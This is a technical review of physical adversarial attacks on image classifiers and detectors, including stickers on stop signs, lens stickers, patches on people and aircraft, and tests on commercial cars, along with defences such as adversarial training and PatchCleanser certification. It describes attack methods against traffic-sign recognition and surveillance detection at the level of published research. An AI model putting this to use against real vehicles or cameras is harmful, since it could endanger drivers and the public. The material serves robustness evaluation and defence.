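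Ji and colleagues compared an existing black-box shadow attack with PGD on image files of traffic signs. The shadows changed pixel values by 19.1 on average, compared with 10.4 for PGD, which can change every pixel.

### Stickers on a stop sign

For their best-known attack, Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign. To choose the positions, they first computed a perturbation over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change where the classifier is most sensitive. They then placed a mask resembling graffiti or abstract art over those areas and recomputed the perturbation with an L2 penalty.

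"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested its attack on two purpose-built classifiers. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, reached 95.7%. For the moving tests, a phone filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame. The success rates are the percentages of pictures in which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen speed limit.

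| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | 15 fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle poster | LISA-CNN | 100 | 100 |
| Graffiti-style words | LISA-CNN | 66.67 | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100 | 84.8 |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80 | 87.5 |

All five failures of the graffiti-style words came at 10 feet or less, so getting closer does not always help the attacker. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the sticker attack succeeded by a small margin, with a score of 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for "stop".

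These rates depend on Eykholt and colleagues having cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign sat where the classifier expected it. With random crops that still contained most of the sign, the stickers caused the classifier to output the chosen speed limit in an average of 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. Counting all misclassifications, the error rates were 90% and 100%, respectively.

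A real car has to find a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) therefore objected that the stickers made by Eykholt and colleagues did not fool standard object detectors. This was true of the original stickers, but Eykholt and colleagues answered that they had studied classifiers, and they soon extended their method to fool YOLO, a detector that does not need the sign to be cropped out of the image first.

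### Patches on people and on the edges of signs

Person detectors were another early target. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recount in *ColorFD*, a paper on hiding aircraft from detectors, that Thys and others adapted Brown and colleagues' patch in 2019 to attack YOLOv2's detection of pedestrians and so fool automated surveillance cameras. Xu and others later put adversarial patterns on T-shirts and tested them in the physical world. Unlike a flat metal sign, a shirt creases as its wearer moves, which distorts the pattern.

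In December 2025, Ji and colleagues described patches that follow the outline of a traffic sign and leave its centre alone, because drivers look at the number or arrow there. A segmentation model finds the sign's edge, and the attacker draws a ring along it whose width is 4% of the picture's shorter side. On average, the ring covers less than a tenth of the picture. A neural network fills the ring with a pattern that has to fool the classifier while matching the sign's colours and texture. For each sign, the attacker averages the loss over four random views, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and small changes in size, brightness and contrast.

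The physical test used whole altered sign images, printed on A4 paper and photographed in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The patches fooled the classifier they were computed on in 78.3% of the photographs, and three other classifiers in 43.3% to 51.7%. The success rate fell as the distance grew.

The figures probably overstate how well the attack works, since Ji and colleagues printed the examples that had transferred best as digital images. The distances were also short, even allowing for the size of the printed signs. If a printed sign is 20 cm wide, photographing it from 1.5 metres is like photographing a 76 cm stop sign from 5.7 metres, and Eykholt and colleagues tested at distances of more than 12 metres.

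The claim that people won't notice the patches also has weak support. Ji and colleagues tested it with image-similarity formulas, not human viewers. Their training tolerates an average colour difference of 12, and they describe any difference from 10 to 49 as clearly noticeable.

### Stickers on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, left the object alone and put a transparent sticker with small dots on the camera lens. A dot that close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a large, faint, blurred spot. For each pixel, with c as the dot's colour:

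x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · c

This is the mask formula with a mask that can take any value between 0 and 1. The mask's value, α, is highest at the centre of the dot and falls with distance. In one of Li and colleagues' illustrations, the dot contributes 30% of the colour at its centre and about 11% 40 pixels away.

The optics rule out the fine patterns that most attacks rely on, so Li and colleagues reversed the usual order and printed dots before computing an attack. They photographed a scene with and without each dot and fitted the formula to the difference. They also printed 50 colours to learn how the camera would record them. The attack used up to ten dots of the kind they had already made. For each dot, they tried every position and colour on a grid and kept the best combination, then adjusted the positions using the gradient.

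Each sticker was designed to make the classifier mistake every object of one class for another, such as keyboards for computer mice. On real video, the stickers produced the target class 52% of the time on average over five pairs of classes (the paper's abstract gives 49.6%), and the classifier's accuracy fell to 27%. Zolfi and colleagues later used the same idea against a detector by putting a film on the lens.

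### Does an attack have to be "deployable"?

Giulivi and colleagues state that a deployable attack must change only pixels of the target object, and that those pixels must fit inside one small, connected region. Attacks made in the physical world show that neither condition is necessary.

Lens stickers fail the first condition because the position of the dots determines where the spots fall, which may be on the keyboard or on the desk around it. They also fail the second because there are several dots. The stop-sign stickers meet the first condition but lie in separate places on the sign. The poster is connected but covers the whole sign. Researchers made all of these and photographed or filmed the results.

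The conditions can be read as describing what is easy for someone standing in front of a sign, and they are good advice for that person. Eykholt and colleagues also avoid the background, because it changes as the camera moves and a pattern that depends on it will stop working. Dots on a lens, however, stay in the same place in the picture when the background changes. Separate pieces risk being misaligned. Eykholt and colleagues cut stickers from a printout of the computed pattern and placed a few large ones, which is far easier than placing 400 single pixels.

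The conditions are therefore convenient but not necessary. The successful attacks all use a pattern that stays fixed relative to either the object or the camera, and that is coarse enough to remain effective after being printed and photographed, unless the attacker has modelled those steps in detail. Ji and colleagues' edge patches illustrate the difference. Their ring is a single connected region, but they make it by expanding the sign's outline both outwards and inwards, so part of it may extend beyond the sign and have no surface to stick to.

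### What physical attackers know about the model

Most of these attackers had access to the model's parameters. Kurakin et al., Eykholt et al., Li et al. and Ji et al. all used gradients to compute their patterns and then printed them.

Eykholt and colleagues defended the white-box assumption partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's recognition system closely enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, saying that no generally effective way to do this exists for commercial systems. If they are right, a real-world attacker has to rely on transfer or queries. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that physical transfer is possible when their printed pictures fooled a phone app running a different model, but they gave no success rate.

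Guo and colleagues' ColorFD is a physical attack designed entirely from queries. The attacker reads the detector's boxes, labels and confidence scores, which makes it a score-based attack, and tries to make aircraft in overhead pictures disappear. It works as follows:

1. The attacker slides small squares of plain colour over an aircraft, queries the detector each time, and notes where its confidence falls most.
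2. They search for the positions and colours of four plain squares in those areas, using differential evolution.
3. When a new candidate fails to beat its parent overall but does at least as well on one aircraft, they copy just that aircraft's squares into the parent, and keep the change if the parent does no worse overall.

Plain squares make the search smaller and avoid most of the printing problem, because the attacker can cut them from coloured paper. An attack using these squares hid 79.6% of 407 aircraft in 100 image files from YOLOv5u. An earlier black-box patch attack hid 42.5%, and the better of two white-box attacks hid 77.6%. On Faster R-CNN, restricting the search to sensitive areas lowered the success rate from 95.1% to 88.2%.

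Guo and colleagues ran a much smaller physical test, in which they stuck paper squares on four metal model aircraft and photographed them with a fixed camera. YOLOv5u missed all four, but an attack that worked only half the time would still succeed on all four about once in 16 tries. The fixed camera also removed the changes of view that make physical attacks hard, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in viewpoint or scale can break the alignment. The test shows that paper and glue can reproduce the computed colours well enough, but it is very weak evidence about whether the attack could hide a real aircraft from a satellite or a drone.

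### Attacks on cars that people can buy

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of these attacks on commercial products. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure and checked whether each car displayed the sign to the driver. All were hiding attacks, which are meant to stop the car from detecting the sign.

Wang and colleagues tested Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE, the only ones that earlier papers had shown to transfer between models in the physical world. Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and then used it on the cars, whose software they could not access.

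Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public detector. Each combination was tested three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations and failed every time in the other 28, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

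Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car. Success on research models poorly predicted success on the commercial cars. RP2 achieved one of the two successes, although it had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in its original tests. FTE had reportedly transferred in 89.8% of cases and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here.

Three attempts are too few to tell much about any one combination. An attack with a true success rate of 30% would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. Twenty-eight such runs of three failures are much harder to explain by chance. Wang and colleagues say their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The "at least" is not justified, because that figure counts every car sold by five brands and they tested only one model from each of four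 brands.

### Why the attacks failed on most cars

Wang and colleagues' main explanation is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

Memory makes hiding attacks harder, because one glimpse of the sign is enough to defeat them. Divide the car's approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let q be the chance that the attack works in any one of them. If the stretches are independent:

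- a hiding attack has to work in every stretch, with probability qᵐ;
- an appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that isn't there, has to work only once, with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

With q = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%. Earlier papers averaged over frames or distances, which would have given both attacks a success rate of 50%.

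Wang and colleagues then printed stop-sign attacks, tested them outdoors on research detectors at distances of up to 30 metres, and estimated how they would affect a car that stores the signs it has detected.

| Attack | White-box, average over distances | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average over distances | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
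| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

RP2 and FTE have higher success rates over the whole approach in transfer tests than in white-box tests, even though white-box attacks have full access to the detector. However, the white-box tests used different detectors, and the whole-approach rate is the product of the rates for each distance range, so one low rate greatly reduces it. White-box RP2 worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres.

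Memory alone cannot explain which cars resisted the attacks. One of the four cars showed no sign of memory and still resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that the attacks fooled had a memory. Wang and colleagues therefore call memory "one potential major factor", and they could not look inside the cars to find the others.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the same sticker in the same light is likely to fail in several stretches together. If it does, the formula underestimates hiding attacks.

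The low speed of the test may also have made the attack less likely to succeed. The cars on the roof drove at 5 mph, so they took about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. At 30 mph, they would have taken just over two. If a car needs a second to memorise a sign and the attack has a 90% chance of working in each second, the formula gives a success rate of about 24% at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The low success rate on the roof might therefore understate the risk at ordinary speeds, at least for cars that memorise signs.

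*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs, designed without access to the car's model, consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because the 2019 attack aimed to make the car misread a sign, while Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs. The effect of memory on a misread sign depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, a question Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

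Appearing attacks may be more dangerous than hiding attacks. Wang and colleagues estimate that SIB's fake stop signs would have a 64.2% transfer success rate against cars that remember detected signs, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack. They based this estimate on research detectors and did not test any fake signs on the four cars.

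## What a robustness claim covers

A robustness claim always refers to a particular set of changes. For the stop-sign photograph, one defender might train a model to withstand shifts of up to 8 brightness steps in every value, and another might prove that no 20-by-20 patch can change the label. Hardly any altered pictures belong to both sets, so each defender's results are poor evidence of robustness to the other set of changes.

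### Training within an L∞ limit

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model while training it. Vassilev and colleagues credit the idea to Goodfellow and others and its further development to Madry and others. For each batch of training pictures, the defender:

1. runs PGD on every picture against the current model, within a limit of ε per value;
2. calculates the loss on the altered pictures, using the correct labels;
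3. adjusts the parameters to lower that loss.

As a formula:

min over θ of E[max J(θ, x + δ, y)], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimization outside them. PGD only approximates the maximum, so this training doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that PGD didn't find. It also takes much more computation, because with ten PGD steps per picture, each training step needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Vassilev and colleagues add that accuracy on unaltered pictures usually falls.

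With ε = 8, changing one colour value by 9 steps is enough to leave the set. A patch attacker may change 1,200 values by up to 255 steps, and the model was not trained on anything like that. The set includes very faint patches, but those have little effect, according to the earlier estimates.

Randomized smoothing covers a different set of perturbations. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. This gives a provable guarantee against perturbations up to a certain L2 length, but patches usually far exceed that length. A 20-by-20 patch can have an L2 length of 34.6, about ten times that of the largest perturbation in the smoothing tests described next.

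### The same models against stickers and patches

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested both defences on a face recogniser for ten people and a classifier for American road signs. They computed the attacks from gradients and simulated them in image files.

Adversarial training and smoothing both worked against the attacks they were built for. When the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8 steps, an adversarially trained face model still got 73.62% of pictures right, while the undefended model got none right. Against perturbations with an L2 length of 3, a smoothed model got 82.98% of faces right, compared with 3.19% for the undefended model.

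Adversarial eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the picture were much harder to resist. Under strong attacks, even the best adversarially trained model got fewer than 40% of faces right. The accuracy of smoothed models fell below 20% under fairly weak attacks, and often to nearly zero under strong ones.

Wu and colleagues then kept adversarial training but changed the attack it used. They slid a grey rectangle over each training picture to find the position that raised the loss most, ran PGD inside the rectangle, and trained the model on the attacked pictures. The rectangles covered about 10% of each face picture and 5% of each sign picture. The table gives the percentage of attacked pictures that each model classified correctly.

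| Attack | No defence | L∞ training | Smoothing | Rectangle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on stop signs | 25 | 42.5 | 62.5 | 90.5 |
| Patch on faces, 5% of picture | 80.69 | 48.26 | 61.99 | 98.72 |
| Patch on faces, 10% | 41.21 | 34.38 | 36.26 | 97.83 |
| Patch on faces, 20% | 9.76 | 23.54 | 24.68 | 81.24 |
| Patch on faces, 25% | 5.75 | 19.02 | 16.02 | 24.19 |
| Patch on signs, 10% | 58.62 | 70.21 | 68.17 | 88.41 |
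| Patch on signs, 25% | 22.47 | 40.77 | 33.10 | 58.71 |

All eight variants of L∞ training that Wu and colleagues tried made the face model less accurate against the smallest patch than it was with no defence, and the best variant reached only 57.38% accuracy. The same kind of training helped on road signs. A defender therefore can't tell from a good L∞ result whether the model has become more or less vulnerable to patches.

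The table somewhat understates how well smoothing can do. A version with half as much noise classified 58.83% of faces correctly with a 10% patch, which is still far below the rectangle-trained model.

Training on rectangles also helped against other attack shapes, including the stop-sign attack's several small rectangles and the non-rectangular eyeglass frames. The patch's size mattered more than its shape. The face model in the table was still 97.18% accurate when the patch covered 15% of the picture, but its accuracy collapsed at 25%, well beyond the size it had trained on.

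Wu and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on robustness to real stickers, since a real attacker also has to cope with changes of angle and lighting. This is true only if the attacker has no better method than theirs. Their patches were universal, and the undefended face model still classified 80.69% of pictures correctly with the smallest one, so a patch computed for each picture might lower accuracy considerably more.

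### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no attack within a given set can succeed on a given picture. *PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, does so for patches by covering parts of the picture and checking whether the label changes. The paper calls these covers "masks", but this report uses "blank squares" to distinguish them from the attacker's mask.

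The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but has to assume a maximum size. The blank squares must then be large enough, and close enough together, for at least one of them to hide the whole patch. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k blank squares in each direction, the spacing s and width w are:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

w = p + s − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. For the stop-sign photograph, with n = 224, p = 20 and k = 6, the spacing is 35 pixels and each blank square is 54 pixels wide. The 36 squares start at rows and columns 0, 35, 70, 105, 140 and 170. A patch on columns 100 to 119, for example, fits inside the squares that span columns 70 to 123. Neighbouring squares overlap by at least 19 pixels, so a 20-pixel patch always fits entirely inside at least one square.

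The defence then works as follows:

1. It blanks out one square at a time and classifies all 36 versions. If they all get the same label, it returns that label.
2. If not, it takes each version whose label is in the minority, adds every possible second blank square, and classifies the results. If all of them get the same minority label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

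### Why the patch cannot win

Before any attack, the defender takes a clean, labelled picture and classifies it with every pair of blank squares placed over it. This takes 666 classifications, 630 with two different squares and 36 with the same square used twice. If the classifier outputs "stop" every time, the picture is certified.

Now suppose an attacker adds a patch to that picture. At least one blank square hides the patch completely, and the picture with that square blanked out is identical to the clean picture with the same square blanked out. The classifier has already labelled that version "stop". There are then three ways in which the defence could return a wrong label, and all of them fail:

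- All 36 versions can't agree on "speed limit" in the first round, because the version without the patch gets "stop".
- "Speed limit" can't pass the second round as a minority label. Whatever the first blank square, one of the second squares hides the patch and brings back "stop".
- "Speed limit" can't win as the majority label either. In that case "stop" is a minority label, and it passes the second round, because a first square that hides the patch leaves only clean pixels for the second round. The defence returns "stop" before it gets to the majority.

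This argument holds for any single patch no larger than the assumed size, as long as the classifier recognises the picture with any two squares missing. The patch can have any colours and position, and the attacker can find them by any method.

### How many pictures earn a certificate

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test pictures that pass this check, and it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack in the set. With a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, *PatchCleanser* reports these figures for ImageNet:

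| Largest patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 pixels, 25% | 20.5% |

When set up to defend against a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defence. The best earlier certified defence had reached 26.0% certified accuracy for a patch of this size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to classifiers that give a picture several labels, still treated PatchCleanser as the state of the art.

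In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim a much higher 75.5% for a 2% patch on ImageNet, using only one round. Their blank squares overlap so heavily that six of them hide any patch. If the labels disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if no label does.

The paper's theorems establish how many squares it takes to hide every possible patch, but the vote must also resist manipulation. Suppose the six versions of the image in which a square hides the patch are all labelled "stop", and the attacker fools the classifier on all but one of the others. "Stop" then appears seven times, so the exact-count rule doesn't apply and the wrong majority label wins. PatchCleanser uses its second round to prevent this. *PatchCleanser* also reports 74.3% for Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that guarantees detecting an attack but not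 recovering the right label. The highest recent claim is 75.5%, but the proof supporting the 62.1% figure is more convincing.

A single round doesn't necessarily take less computation, either. Lyu and colleagues' settings for a 2% patch require 1,176 blank squares by their formula, more than the 666 pairs in PatchCleanser's full check.

Traffic signs are harder to certify than these figures suggest, because a blank square can hide the part that identifies the sign. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs and a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With an ordinary ResNet-50, they could certify only 4.8% of pictures. A smaller network misclassified about 3% of pictures when a square at the border was blanked out, but 50% to 59% when the square covered the centre, because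 speed-limit signs look the same without their digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 on pictures with pairs of squares blanked out, favouring squares near the centre. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%. The improvement looks larger than it should, because PatchCleanser's developers had also fine-tuned their classifiers on partly covered pictures, and the baseline left out that step.

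A high certified accuracy doesn't mean a car can check each sign as it drives past, because the certificate starts from a clean picture with a known label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the check uses the model's own label for the picture instead, it always fails on a successfully attacked copy of a certified picture. It fails because the blank square that hides the patch restores the original label, which differs from the model's label for the attacked picture. The paper's alternative uses up to four blank squares at once and can certify some attacked pictures. On ImageNet, the paper reports 35.1% certified accuracy for attacked pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide.

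### A scratch against a patch certificate

A scratch can defeat PatchCleanser while changing fewer pixels than the patch PatchCleanser was designed to stop. A one-pixel-wide diagonal scratch from the top left corner of the stop-sign photograph to the bottom right changes 224 pixels, compared with 400 for a 20-by-20 patch. Each of PatchCleanser's blank squares is only 54 columns wide, so one square hides at most 54 pixels of the scratch and leaves at least 170 visible, and two leave at least 116.

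The first step of the proof therefore fails, because no blank square restores a clean picture. All 36 versions could get the label "speed limit", and the defence would return that label in the first round. The certificate would still be valid, since it applies only to changes inside one 20-by-20 square.

The defender could assume a larger patch. The curved scratch from the earlier example spans 105 columns and 56 rows, so it fits inside a 112-by-112 square. Protection against every patch of that size would also cover the scratch, but certified accuracy on ImageNet would be only 20.5%. For the diagonal scratch, the blank square would have to cover the whole picture. The size of the square depends on how far the scratch extends and hardly at all on how many pixels it changes.

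Blank areas of other shapes can hide some lines. *PatchCleanser* describes six kinds of blank rectangle that together can hide any upright rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, including a horizontal or vertical scratch one pixel wide and 224 pixels long. In a test on 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for squares of the same area. These rectangles can't hide a diagonal line from corner to corner, because the smallest upright rectangle around it is the whole picture. A defender could add diagonal and curved strips, but the classifier would then have to recognise the picture with any two of the blank areas applied.

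Several scratches are harder to certify against than one. To hide K separate patches, the defender needs K blank squares at once, and the certificate has to check combinations of 2K squares. In the same set of tests, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, despite the equal total area. The three scratches that Giulivi and colleagues used would require combinations of six blank shapes. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign were also in separate places, so a certificate for one small patch doesn't cover that attack either.

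A faint full-image attack is outside the certificate for the same reason. Blanking out any part of the picture leaves the perturbation everywhere else.

### When the attacker knows the defence

PatchCleanser's guarantee holds whatever access the attacker has, even if they have the model's parameters, know where every blank square goes and have unlimited computing time. A defence without a proof has only withstood the attacks people have tried on it, so the evidence for it depends heavily on who tried and what they knew.

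Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing each new defence with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs specifically against it. They describe how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and others later bypassed 13 defences. Reusing well-known attacks is a much weaker test, partly because gradient masking can make them fail.

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture. Rounding usually removes a tiny change, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary PGD gets stuck. An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when running the classifier but ignore it when computing the gradient, as physical attackers do with printing and photography. Vassilev and colleagues report that a technique of this kind, called backward pass differentiable approximation, bypassed several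 defences that relied on masking gradients.

Black-box tests can miss such weaknesses. If a defender tests the rounding model only with pictures transferred from an ordinary classifier, the fooling rate may be low only because the pictures were made to fool that classifier. An attacker who learns about the rounding can compute pictures that fool the rounding model more often.

Vassilev and colleagues identify three defences that have held up better than most: adversarial training, certified methods such as randomized smoothing, and formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a network's outputs. All three reduce accuracy or require more computation, and formal verification is hard to apply to large networks.

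The traffic-sign experiment shows how much the choice of test can matter. Saxena and colleagues also attacked the pictures with patches computed against the classifier alone, without PatchCleanser. With the defence, their ResNet-50 classified 85.7% of the attacked pictures correctly. An adaptive attacker would look for a patch that also upsets the vote between blanked-out versions, and could lower that accuracy. Accuracy against the best possible patch must therefore be between the certified 60.0% and the measured 85.7%. The gap may be smaller on other kinds of pictures. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which ran real patch attacks against defences that certify detection, found that certified and measured results were much closer on ImageNet than on traffic signs.
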